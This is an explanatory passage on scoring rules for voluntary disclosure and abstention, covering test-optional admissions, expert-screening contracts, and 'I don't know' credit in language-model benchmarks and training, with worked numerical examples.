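US colleges have provided a large test of this theory by letting applicants withhold their scores on standardized tests such as the SAT. Chen and Jin (2025), in *Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores*, cite figures showing that the share of applicants who reported an SAT score fell from 73 percent in 2019–20 to 40 percent in 2020–21, when most colleges dropped the requirement during the Covid-19 pandemic. At the University of Texas at Austin, 42 percent of applicants for autumn 2024 submitted scores, with a median of 1420. The majority withheld theirs, even though the withheld scores were clearly lower, with a median of 1160.

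In *Test-Optional Admissions*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2024) explain the lack of unravelling by assuming that a college can commit in advance to a test score that it will impute to applicants who submit none. All applicants want to look as good as possible, so only those who scored below the imputed score stay silent. The imputed score works like a scorer's published default, except that a forecaster under a proper score with a bonus for abstaining stays silent when their belief is close to the default on either side.

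It is harder to explain why a college would want such a policy. In *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik prove that, under certain assumptions, a college that requires scores can do at least as well as one that makes them optional. The college requiring scores could ask every applicant whether they would have submitted their score if given the choice, and promise to ignore the scores of those who answer no. Each applicant would then have the same options and the same chances of admission as under the optional policy. The college could usually do better still by making some use of the scores it had promised to ignore.

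The proof allows for groups with different scores and for students who can afford more preparation than others. A college that sees the scores can adjust them to enrol a more diverse class, which colleges often say optional scores help them to do. Dartmouth, for example, regards a 1400 as a greater achievement when it comes from a school with low average scores.

An optional policy can make sense if one of the assumptions fails. During the pandemic, many students could not sit the test. Some students may refuse on principle to apply to colleges that require scores, and admissions officers may give scores more weight than the college wants. An optional policy can also improve a college's place in published rankings, because the average submitted score rises when weaker applicants withhold theirs. A college's inability to commit would not by itself explain the policy, because disclosure would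 then unravel until nearly everyone submitted.

In *Test-Optional Admissions*, Dessein and colleagues propose that colleges make scores optional in response to social pressure. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the public wants a college to admit everyone above 40, and the college wants only those above 60. If the college sees every score, people object when it rejects applicants between 40 and 60. The model measures each objection by how far the score is above 40, which averages 2 points across all applicants. The college can instead announce that it will treat a missing score as 60 and admit only applicants with higher scores. Those at or below 60 then have no reason to submit. Their average score is 30, below the public's cutoff of 40, so the public agrees with rejecting them, even though the college admits the same students as before.

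Hiding scores also helps a college that is less selective than the public would be. If the college wants to admit everyone, the public objects to applicants who score below 40, by an average of 8 points per applicant. If the college sees no scores, every applicant has an expected score of 50, so the public doesn't object to admitting any of them.

The public in this model realizes that applicants who withhold their scores tend to have low ones. But it judges each decision by the information the college has, and does not blame the college for choosing to have less. If the public judged the college by what the hidden scores would have shown, the college would gain nothing by hiding them. A forecaster's client may be less forgiving and ask why nobody looked at the missing information.

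Many colleges promise not to hold a missing score against an applicant. Dessein and colleagues interpret this as imputing the score one would expect from the rest of the application, without allowing for the applicant's choice to stay silent. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the college would impute 50, so applicants scoring below 50 would withhold their scores, and their real average would be 25. Applicants with low scores but otherwise strong applications gain from the promise, while some with middling scores and applications lose. When the social pressure is weak, or when the college largely agrees with the public, the college does worse than if it required scores.

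### Experiments on withheld scores

Chen and Jin studied what people do when nobody tells them how a college will treat a missing score. They had 285 undergraduates at the University of Maryland play 50 rounds of an admission game. In each round, a computer gave every player a public number (1, 3 or 5) and a private number from 1 to 5, which matched the public one 60 percent of the time. Players chose whether to report the private number. The computer then added each player's two numbers, using a guess for any private number withheld, and admitted the half with the highest totals. Players earned 6 dollars for each admission in two randomly chosen rounds.

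Half the time, the computer guessed that a withheld number equaled the player's public number. Otherwise, it based its guess on the numbers reported by players it had admitted in the previous round. A harsh version guessed half the 25th percentile of those numbers, and a lenient version guessed the midpoint between their 25th and 75th percentiles.

Under the harsh version, players reported a private 1 in 22 percent of cases, a 3 in 49 percent and a 5 in 94 percent, so the scores unravelled only partly. Players were also less willing to report a middling number if their public number was good. In the last 30 rounds of the harsh version, 90 percent of those with a private 3 reported it when their public number was 1, but only 21 percent did when it was 5. A good public number leads to a more generous guess, which makes silence more attractive. A forecaster with an excellent reputation may have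 a similar reason to withhold a weak forecast.

The players found it hard to work out the computer's guesses from their results. For a player with a public number of 3, the computer's average guess was about 2.6 in the harsh version and 3.9 in the lenient one. Players with a private 3 should always have reported it in the harsh version, but only 49 percent did. One of Chen and Jin's statistical models estimates that after 50 rounds players expected a guess of about 3.0 in the harsh version and 3.2 in the lenient one, which is less than a sixth of the real difference. This is another reason for scorers to publish their defaults, since forecasters may not learn them from their scores.

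A computer played the college in this experiment, so the results show how people decide to stay silent but not how they interpret others' silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested both in an experiment where one person could report or withhold a number and another had to guess it. Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld less favourable ones. Without repeated feedback, many guessers were not sceptical enough about withheld numbers. If readers of forecasts are equally trusting, an operator can benefit from hiding an unwelcome probability, even where a fully rational reader would infer why it was hidden.

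### Paying only the informed

Readers could avoid this guesswork if a payment rule attracted informed forecasters and deterred everyone else. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), in *Contracts and uncertainty*, prove that no such rule exists under broad conditions. In their model, a decision-maker offers a contract to someone who claims to be an expert. Anyone who accepts must state a probability, and then receives or pays an amount that depends on that probability and the outcome. An informed expert knows the true probability almost exactly. An uninformed one knows nothing about it and accepts only if the contract is worth having in the worst case.

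Olszewski and Sandroni show that even an uninformed expert this cautious will accept any contract that an informed expert would accept for every possible true probability.

Suppose, for example, that the contract pays a fixed fee minus the Brier loss. An informed expert who knows that the probability is 50 percent expects a loss of 0.25, so the fee must be at least 0.25 for experts with every possible belief to accept. But anyone can guarantee a loss of exactly 0.25 by reporting 50 percent, so the uninformed can accept without risk.

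Under other contracts, uninformed experts have to choose their answers at random. Suppose a contract pays 10 dollars for naming the correct outcome and charges 9 dollars for naming the wrong one. An informed expert, who names the more likely outcome, can expect to gain at least 50 cents. An uninformed expert who always gives the same answer could have an expected loss of as much as 9 dollars. But one who tosses a coin has an even chance of being right whatever the true probability is, so they also expect to gain 50 cents.

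The general proof treats the contract as a game between the uninformed expert and nature.

1. Nature chooses the true probability, and the expert chooses a report, possibly at random.
2. If nature had to choose first and the expert saw its choice, the expert could report the true probability. This would bring a positive expected payment, because the informed expert accepts the contract.
3. By the minimax theorem, an expert who can choose reports at random can guarantee the same expected payment when choosing first.
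4. Some random mixture of reports therefore has a positive expected payment whatever the true probability is.

Olszewski and Sandroni extend this to contracts that run for many periods, if payments are bounded. A longer record does not help, because the uninformed expert can randomize over whole theories of how events will unfold.

### A shared prior as the default

The proof depends on step 2, which requires the contract to attract informed experts of every possible belief, including those who would only confirm what the decision-maker already thinks. *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) argues that the decision-maker doesn't need to attract experts who would only confirm that view. It restricts the probabilities an informed expert might hold and shows when a contract can then separate the informed from the uninformed. According to *Testing Experts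 Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026), both sides must share a prior over the possible probabilities, and the average under that prior must not be one of them.

The running example can meet this condition. Suppose everyone agrees that an informed expert would have found either 2 percent (with a 0.6 chance) or 22 percent, which again average 10 percent, the uninformed expert's belief. The decision-maker uses 10 percent as the default and pays the default's Brier loss minus the expert's, less an entry fee of 0.005. An expert with belief p who answers honestly expects

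(p − 0.10)² − 0.005.

| Expert | Belief | Expected payment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, with evidence against the event | 2 percent | +0.0014 | Answer |
| Informed, with evidence for the event | 22 percent | +0.0094 | Answer |
| Uninformed, with the shared prior | 10 percent | −0.0050 | Abstain |
| Uninformed, with a groundless hunch | 20 percent | +0.0050 | Answer |

With the fee, an expert abstains if their belief is between about 3 and 17 percent. The uninformed expert's belief is in that range, and neither of the informed ones is. If informed experts could also arrive at exactly 10 percent, they would abstain too, but the default would then be right.

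The payment rule depends on the expert sharing the prior, as the last row of the table shows. There, an uninformed expert who believes the probability is 20 percent expects to beat the default and accepts the contract. The rule deters only people who know they have nothing to add, so an overconfident model like the one Wang tested on price charts would pay the fee and answer.

Sandroni's *At Least Do No Harm* (2014) proposes a contract with a less ambitious goal. It gives a charlatan (an uninformed person posing as an expert) a reason to repeat what the client already believes, but doesn't make them refuse. In a review for the online law journal Jotwell, Joshua Teitelbaum gives the example of a company that wants to know how likely the tax authorities are to disallow a deduction. The company pays the expert a fixed fee, plus the Brier loss of its own prior minus the Brier loss of the expert's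 forecast.

An informed expert does best by reporting the true probability. A charlatan who considers every probability possible, and wants the highest worst-case expected payment, does best by repeating the company's prior. If that prior is 10 percent, answering 10 percent earns exactly the fixed fee. Any other answer has a worst-case expected payment below the fee. For example, if the charlatan says 25 percent and the true probability is zero, the expected payment is 0.0525 below the fee. The company therefore pays the charlatan for an answer that leaves it with the same belief as a blank would have.

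The company has to state its prior in the contract so that a charlatan can repeat it. The result holds for any proper scoring rule, and one outcome is enough to settle the payment. Teitelbaum considers the charlatan's extreme caution the strongest assumption, but fairly reasonable for someone who has no idea of the true probability. A charlatan who likes to gamble, or who has a hunch, would still report something other than the prior.

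### A rival, a pilot study or a long record

The default in such a contract can also come from another expert. In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, Barreras and Riascos (2019) propose paying each of two experts the rival's Brier loss minus their own, plus a small bonus. An informed expert always expects at least the bonus, because no report has a lower expected loss than the true probability. An uninformed expert may face an informed rival. Suppose the uninformed expert thinks the probability could be 10 or 30 percent. The safest report is 20 percent, which is ten points off in either case and so loses an expected 0.01 to an informed rival, before the bonus. If the bonus is 0.005, a sufficiently cautious expert declines.

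Randomizing doesn't help here, because it only makes the report less accurate on average. But the contract fails if the uninformed experts can be sure of giving identical forecasts, since each then collects the bonus. Two systems that copied the same market price, for example, would both collect it. The decision-maker also needs some idea of which probabilities an uninformed expert considers possible, because the bonus has to be small compared with the distance between those probabilities.

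Whitmeyer and Zhang define an expert as someone who knows how to find things out, which may suit a forecasting system with access to good sources. Suppose a clinical trial has either a 75 or a 25 percent chance of success, depending on which of two theories is right. Someone who thinks the theories equally likely puts the chance at 50 percent. A specialist, unlike a charlatan, can run a pilot study that points to the right theory three times out of four. Whoever accepts the contract on offer receives 45 dollars at the start. In return, they name the outcome they consider less likely and pay 100 dollars if it happens.

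A charlatan whose belief is 50 percent expects to lose 5 dollars and declines. The pilot study reduces the specialist's chance of paying the penalty from 50 to 37.5 percent, so the specialist expects to gain 7.50 dollars before paying for the study. If the study costs less than this, the specialist accepts, although both started with the same belief.

Such a contract deters only some charlatans. One who puts the chance of success at 30 percent would accept it, because he would name success as the less likely outcome and expect to gain 15 dollars. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract that every expert would accept can deter charlatans of every belief. They assume that the expert is indifferent to risk and that the decision-maker knows roughly how useful and how expensive the expert's research would be.

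A decision-maker who deals with the same expert for a long time may not need to find out whether the expert is informed. In Olszewski and Pęski's *The Principal-Agent Approach to Testing Experts*, the decision-maker offers the expert a menu of contracts, including one under which the expert gives no forecast and the decision-maker takes a default action. If both are patient, an informed expert leaves the decision-maker almost as well off as if the expert had honestly revealed everything and been paid only when the forecasts were worth more than they cost.

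### Experts with a stake in the decision

The experts in these models care only about their payments. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers experts who also care about the decision that follows. In one example, a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall asks a weather forecaster for the probability of rain. The forecaster is related to the owner of the hall and may receive a kickback if the mayor rents it.

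Suppose the kickback is 100 dollars, and the mayor will rent the hall if the forecast probability of rain is at least 40 percent. Without a forecast, the mayor will also rent the hall, to be safe. The forecaster believes the probability is 20 percent. If the forecaster says so, the mayor will hold the ceremony in the park and the forecaster will lose the kickback. The forecaster therefore abstains, despite having information that would change the mayor's decision.

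Boutilier proposes a payment to the expert that accounts for the kickback. Let Bᵢ(p) be the benefit that an expert with belief p expects from decision i, and let G(p) be the total the expert expects from answering honestly, counting both the payment and the benefit from the resulting decision. The payment must equal a proper score minus the expert's benefit from whatever decision the mayor takes, so that the expert can't gain by changing the decision. Boutilier also gives two conditions for the expert to have a reason to take part.

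- *Weak participation:* the expected payment for an honest answer is never negative. This means that G(p) is at least the expert's benefit from the decision that the honest answer leads to.
- *Strong participation:* G(p) is at least the largest of the Bᵢ(p), so the expert does at least as well by answering as under the decision they like best.

Weak participation may not be enough. Suppose the mayor pays the forecaster 250 dollars if it rains, minus 100 dollars if the ceremony takes place in the hall. A forecaster who answers honestly never expects to lose money, and can't gain by lying. But at a 20 percent chance of rain, the forecaster expects 50 dollars from answering and 100 from staying silent, and so abstains.

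The cheapest rule that satisfies strong participation pays 100 dollars if the honest answer leads the mayor to choose the park, and nothing if it leads to the hall. The forecaster then gets 100 dollars either way, so they have no reason to abstain or lie, but also no positive reason to be honest. The mayor can provide one by adding a small payment based on the Brier loss.

Such compensation can be expensive, and it makes sense only if the decision matters more to the mayor than to the forecaster. Boutilier advises decision-makers to look for experts who want the same decisions as they do, or who have little at stake. An employer may also be able to require a forecast.

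The mayor must also know the size of the kickback. If the mayor knows each of the forecaster's possible benefits only to within a 10-dollar range, the forecaster may gain by misreporting, but never more than 20 dollars. The limit falls to 10 dollars if the mayor estimates every benefit the same way, such as by always using the low end of the range. The temptation to misreport is greatest when the probability of rain is near 40 percent, where the mayor loses little from a wrong choice.

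A mayor who knows about the kickback might infer from the forecaster's silence that the day will probably be dry, since a forecaster who expected rain would have no reason to hide it. The mayor could then choose the park and save the money, and the forecaster would gain nothing by abstaining. But if the forecaster might have had no data that week, the silence is weaker evidence of dry weather, and renting the hall could still be the better choice.

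## Credit for "I don't know" in tests of language models

The designers of a factual test can give "I don't know" a fixed score, called the abstention credit, so that they don't have to interpret a model's decision not to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and "I don't know" earns t. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns an average of p points, so the model should answer when p is above t and abstain when p is below t.

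If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model with 60 percent confidence in its answer has an expected score of 0.60 from answering and should abstain, while at 80 percent confidence the expected score is 0.80 and the model should answer.

Designers can also give nothing for abstaining and deduct a penalty L for each wrong answer. Answering is then worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when p is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of L therefore leads to the same choices as a credit of

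t = L/(1 + L).

A credit of 0.75 is equivalent to a penalty of 3. With that penalty, the expected loss from answering is 0.6 points for the model that is 60 percent sure, and the expected gain is 0.2 points for the one that is 80 percent sure. A credit of 0.5 is equivalent to a penalty of 1, and a credit of 0.9 to a penalty of 9.

Ordinary accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, gives "I don't know" the same score as an error, so t and L are both 0. Any answer with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model with no information about somebody's birthday. The model has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point if it guesses 10 September and no chance if it answers "I don't know".

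### How a credit differs from a default probability

With a default probability, abstaining lowers a system's score least when its belief is near the default, which is where the abstention band lies. An abstention credit instead rewards abstaining when the system's best answer is likely to be wrong, so the same belief can make it better to abstain under one rule and to answer under the other.

Suppose a test turns the running example into a yes/no question and gives a credit of 0.75 for abstaining. A system should say "yes" if it puts the probability above 75 percent, say "no" if it puts it below 25 percent, and abstain in between. The uninformed system, at 10 percent, should say "no", for an expected score of 0.90. The informed system, at 25 percent, has an expected score of 0.75 whether it says "no" or abstains. If further evidence raised its probability to 40 percent, it should abstain,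 even though it would have far more evidence than the uninformed system. With a default of 10 percent and a bonus of 0.01 for abstaining instead, the uninformed system would abstain and the one at 40 percent would answer.

On questions about rare events, credit for "I don't know" rewards systems for repeating the base rate, and can make a system less likely to answer when it has evidence that points away from that rate. The credit works better on questions with many possible answers, such as who won a certain match in 1987, because a model without the relevant knowledge is unlikely to guess correctly.

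### Exams that deduct points for errors

United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* compares such scoring to older versions of the SAT, which deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. This is equivalent to giving 0.2 points for a blank answer and deducting nothing for a wrong one. A random guess had a 20 percent chance of being right, so blind guessing gained nothing on average. But a student who could rule out one option had a 25 percent chance of guessing correctly, so guessing gained 0.0625 points on average.

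Cautious students lose those points by skipping questions. Katherine Baldiga's *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014) tested this with practice questions from the SAT's history tests. When wrong answers carried no penalty, everyone answered every question. When they carried a small penalty and Baldiga presented the task as an SAT, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew as much and were as confident. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse. An exam with a penalty therefore measures willingness to take risks as well as knowledge, and a test for language models could too.

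In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow derived the same rule for machines that can reject an input, the setting of rejection learning. A credit of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty for rejection that is a quarter of the penalty for an error.

### What the leaderboards reward

Most well-known tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) examines four benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, all of which give 0 for declining to answer. On the two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, a random guess earns 0.25 on average. HumanEval and GSM8K ask for computer programs and answers to maths problems, so a blind guess earns almost nothing, but any attempt with a chance of success still scores better on average than abstaining. In a 2025 preprint, the computer scientist Adam Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that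 only WildBench gave even partial credit for "I don't know".

OpenAI shows how this can mislead, using results from two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table add the score each model would have received if the test gave credit for abstaining.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 percent | 24 percent |
| Wrong | 26 percent | 75 percent |
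| Abstained | 52 percent | 1 percent |
| Average score, credit of 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Average score, credit of 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model, though it makes nearly three times as many errors. A credit of 0.04 for each "I don't know" is enough to reverse the ranking. Neither model does well when the credit is 0.5 or 0.75, since a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would earn that score.

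OpenAI argues that adding a few honesty tests will not change much while hundreds of other tests reward guessing, and that the main benchmarks need new scoring. Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. A reader could then apply any penalty to the results, as in the table. But the calculation assumes that the models would have behaved the same way under every scoring rule. If the testers had announced a credit of 0.75, either model might have abstained more often.

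### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), adding an instruction to each question that states the credit for abstaining. The instruction says that an abstention will count as a fraction t of a right answer, and tells the model to abstain if its probability of being right is below t. The model then doesn't have to infer how much an error matters to the tester.

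The penalty for a wrong answer has to match the confidence threshold. An earlier version of the instruction, in the 2025 preprint, told models to answer only if they were more than 75 percent confident but gave the penalty as 2 points instead of 3. With a penalty of 2, a model should answer whenever it is more than 67 percent sure, so a model that was 70 percent sure could not have followed both parts of the instruction.

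Testers can also repeat the questions at several values of t, which reveals more than a single value can. Suppose a model's confidence in an answer is c, and it gives the answer exactly when the credit is below c. Its average score over all credits from 0 to 1 is

1 − (1 − c)²/2 if the answer is right, and

1/2 − c²/2 if it is wrong.

Each expression subtracts half the Brier loss of c, so a model that acted on a false level of confidence would lower its expected score. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) mentions the general result that proper scoring rules are mixtures of single-threshold scores.

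Kalai and colleagues tried their instruction on four leading models of the time, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The table gives the models' average scores on the penalty scale, as Moon reproduces them. A model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
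| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

All four models abstained more often when t was higher, but they still gave too many wrong answers. The penalty scale magnifies the losses at t = 0.9. Gemini's −1.50 becomes 0.75 on the credit scale, where always abstaining scores 0.90. The difference of 0.15 equals the share of questions Gemini answered multiplied by the gap between 90 percent and its accuracy on them. That share can't be more than 1, so Gemini was right on at most 75 percent of the questions it answered. By the same calculation, none of the four models was right on more than 80 percent, although the instruction was to answer only if they were at least 90 percent sure.

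A model can score badly in this way because it overestimates its chance of being right, or because it doesn't apply the threshold to its estimate. The scores alone don't show which is the cause.

### Models that respond to the wording more than the number

Moon tried to separate them, using open models whose training stages are public. The main experiment covered 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), one from each of three successive training stages of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon tested them on 500 short factual questions, varying t and whether the prompt contained an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the checkpoints abstained on average.

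| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4 percent | 24 percent | 20 percent | 19 percent |
| With the extra line | 54 percent | 93 percent | 91 percent | 92 percent |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen or stayed the same. A tester who saw only the 91 percent figure might have concluded that the models were following a strict rule.

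Abstention had little room to rise from 93 percent, but Moon also tested four other models that abstained on only 38 to 66 percent of questions with the extra line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

Another explanation is that the checkpoints may have given nearly all their answers less than a 50 percent chance of being right, in which case abstaining at every t would be correct. Moon accepts that most of the results with the extra line fit this explanation. Those probabilities would have been far too low, however. When Moon asked the checkpoints whether their answers were true and corrected the resulting probabilities using the known results, the corrected figures justified answering 46 percent of the questions at t = 0.5, and 71 percent of those answers were right.

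Without the extra line, the checkpoints' choices were harder to defend. They abstained 5.5 points less often at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.5. They abstained at some value of t and then answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5 percent of questions, and one checkpoint did so on 40 percent. No fixed belief about the answer can justify this, although Moon points out that the stated threshold might change what a model believes.

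Moon then told the checkpoints the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt described a quiz without giving a question or answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with real questions, but raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed how often they abstained on their own answers by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Comparing a given probability with a threshold seems to be a different skill from deciding when to answer.

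If models can't apply the threshold, the tester or operator can correct their stated probabilities and withhold any answer whose corrected probability is below t. This reliably reduces the number of answers as t rises, but the correction has to suit the questions. When the correction was based on results from the same set of questions, this method scored 0.067 points per question higher than the extra line at t = 0.5, and there was no clear difference at t = 0.75. When Moon took the correction from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the method scored 0.071 points per question lower than the extra line at t = 0.75.

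All these models are much smaller than the leading ones, which at least abstained more when Kalai and colleagues raised the threshold t. But larger models can also fail to follow a stated threshold. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions when its instructions set the threshold at only 10 percent.

### Rewards of 0.2, 0.8 and 40 points

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models the points for each outcome but not how sure they had to be to answer. They gave GPT-5 mini, on its minimal reasoning setting, the 14,267 questions of PopQA. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. If "I don't know" earns g points and the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) is above g, which means p is above (1 + g)/2.

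| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer if surer than | Coverage | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 50 percent | 85 percent | 49 percent |
| 0.2 | 60 percent | 69 percent | 42 percent |
| 0.4 | 70 percent | 69 percent | 42 percent |
| 0.6 | 80 percent | 68 percent | 42 percent |
| 0.8 | 90 percent | 65 percent | 40 percent |

Mentioning a reward of 0.2 for abstaining reduced coverage by 16 points. Raising the reward to 0.8 reduced coverage by only another 4 points, although the model should then have answered only when it was at least 90 percent sure. Moon considers these results consistent with the ones for open models, because both suggest that whether a prompt rewards abstaining matters more than the size of the reward.

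The model did not respond optimally to extreme payoffs. With a penalty of 100 points for an error and a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, it should have answered only when it was more than 99 percent sure, but about 42 percent of its answers were still wrong. Zong and colleagues also tried a reward of 40 points for abstaining, while a right answer still earned 1, so abstaining always scored higher than answering. The share of errors fell to 28.5 percent, but the model still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right.

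To check whether the model was abstaining on the right questions, Zong and colleagues made it give its best guess after each "I don't know". Their full method combines the announced payoffs, a request for the model's confidence, and a short list of principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this method and a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, GPT-5 mini abstained on 64 percent of the questions it would have got wrong and answered 81 percent of those it would have got right. It could clearly identify its weak answers to some extent, but its average score of about 0.34 was lower than the 0.4 it would have earned by always abstaining.

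A simple confidence cutoff did slightly better than the full method for this model. Zong and colleagues dropped the payoffs and principles, ranked the answers by the model's stated confidence, and kept the same number of answers as the full method had. This withheld 66 percent of the wrong answers and kept 82 percent of the right ones. The full method did better than the cutoff for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B.

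The experiments also confirm how sensitive models are to wording. When a prompt allowed "I don't know" but didn't mention payoffs or ask for confidence, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2 percent of the questions, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70 percent.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a well-known leaderboard for factual knowledge run by the firm Artificial Analysis, already penalizes errors. It adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives 0 for an abstention, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure. According to Ravikumar, only three of 36 models scored above zero in the first results, published in 2025, so nearly all the others would have done better by never answering.

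Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. Calculated from OpenAI's published SimpleQA results, the rate is 33 percent for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99 percent for o4-mini.

Such a difference can greatly affect the score. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, gpt-5-thinking-mini would average −0.04 points per question on those results and o4-mini would average −0.51, although the two models were right about equally often.

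A lower hallucination rate isn't always better. Suppose a model is 70 percent sure of each of its answers to 100 questions, and this confidence is accurate. If it answers them all, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 40. Its hallucination rate is 100 percent, because it never abstained. If it abstains on all of them, its hallucination rate and its score are both 0. The test's scoring favours answering here, so a high hallucination rate does not by itself prove that a model guessed when it should have abstained.

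### Scoring the belief placed on "I don't know"

All these tests score only the reply a model gives. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes scoring the probabilities a model assigns to every possible reply, including "I don't know". On a multiple-choice question, two models might each assign 40 percent to the right answer. One spreads 59 percent over the wrong answers and leaves 1 percent for "I don't know", while the other assigns 21 percent to the wrong answers and 39 percent to "I don't know". Both choose the right answer, but Burns considers the first model more dangerous because it puts nearly all of its remaining probability on wrong answers.

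Burns's distributional correctness score is

(probability of the right answer − total probability of the wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know").

The first model scores −0.19 and the second +0.12. A model that is certain of the right answer scores 1, one that is certain of a wrong answer scores −1, and one that puts all its probability on "I don't know" scores 0. Moving probability from wrong answers to "I don't know" always raises the score.

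The formula can also include weights. If errors count three times as much as right answers, for example, a model should put all its probability on one answer only if that answer is more than 75 percent likely to be right. An ordinary penalty of 3 gives the same threshold.

The score doesn't reward honest probabilities. Suppose a question has two answers and a model is 60 percent confident in the first. Assigning 60 and 40 percent gives an expected score of 0.04, while assigning 100 percent to the first gives 0.2. If no answer is more than 50 percent likely, the model does best by assigning 100 percent to "I don't know". A model that maximized this score would therefore make the same choices as under an ordinary penalty of 1, and its stated probabilities would not show its confidence.

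Burns acknowledges that the score is not proper and says this is deliberate. Factual questions have settled answers, so in Burns's view it makes no sense to ask a model how often each option is correct. But a probability can also express a degree of belief about a settled fact, such as whether a patient already has a disease, and a Brier loss rewards reporting that belief honestly, just as it does for a forecast of tomorrow's weather.

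Burns added an "I don't know" option to 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and tested six fairly small models. On half the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best score was 0.19, by Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 68 percent.

Part of this pattern comes from the number of options. A model that spreads its probability evenly over two answers and "I don't know" scores 0, but with four answers it scores −0.32, because three of them are wrong. Every model scored below zero on six benchmarks, all of which offer more than two answers. Scores were close to zero or higher on the four benchmarks with only two answers. A model can therefore get a negative score by spreading its probability widely, as well as by putting high probability on a wrong answer.

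The probability of "I don't know" in this score is also the probability that the model will produce a particular text. In Moon's experiments, one line of instructions changed how often models abstained by 71 percentage points, so a tester who worded the option or the prompt differently might well get a different score from the same model.

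## Training language models with a reward for abstaining

Telling a model in the prompt that it will get credit for answering "I don't know" often has little effect, so researchers have tried giving that credit during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a program gives each attempt a numerical reward. Training then makes attempts like those with high rewards more likely.

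A three-valued reward gives a model the most for a right answer, the least for a wrong one, and something in between for abstaining. Suppose these rewards are 1, 0 and c. Suppose also that half of the training questions are easy, with the model having a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, and half are hard, with a 20 percent chance for each.

If c is 0.1, guessing at a hard question earns 0.2 on average, more than abstaining, so training doesn't discourage guessing. If c is 0.95, abstaining earns more than answering even on the easy questions, and the model should learn to withhold answers that would be right nine times out of ten. Any value between 0.2 and 0.9 should make the model answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones. In experiments, the range of values that works has often been much narrower.

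### From no abstentions to nothing else

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the researchers varied the reward for "I don't know". The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

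| Reward for abstaining | Answer if surer than | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 percent | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 percent | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50 percent | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65 percent | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

A blind guess among four options earns −0.5 on average, so a reward of −0.5 gives a model no reason to abstain, and neither model did. At 0.3, Granite abstained on everything. That was probably too cautious even by the standard of its own reward. When Granite trained with a reward of 0, about 71 percent of the answers it still gave were right, which would have made them worth giving at 0.3 too. (The test had only about 100 questions, so this figure rests on some 20 answers.)

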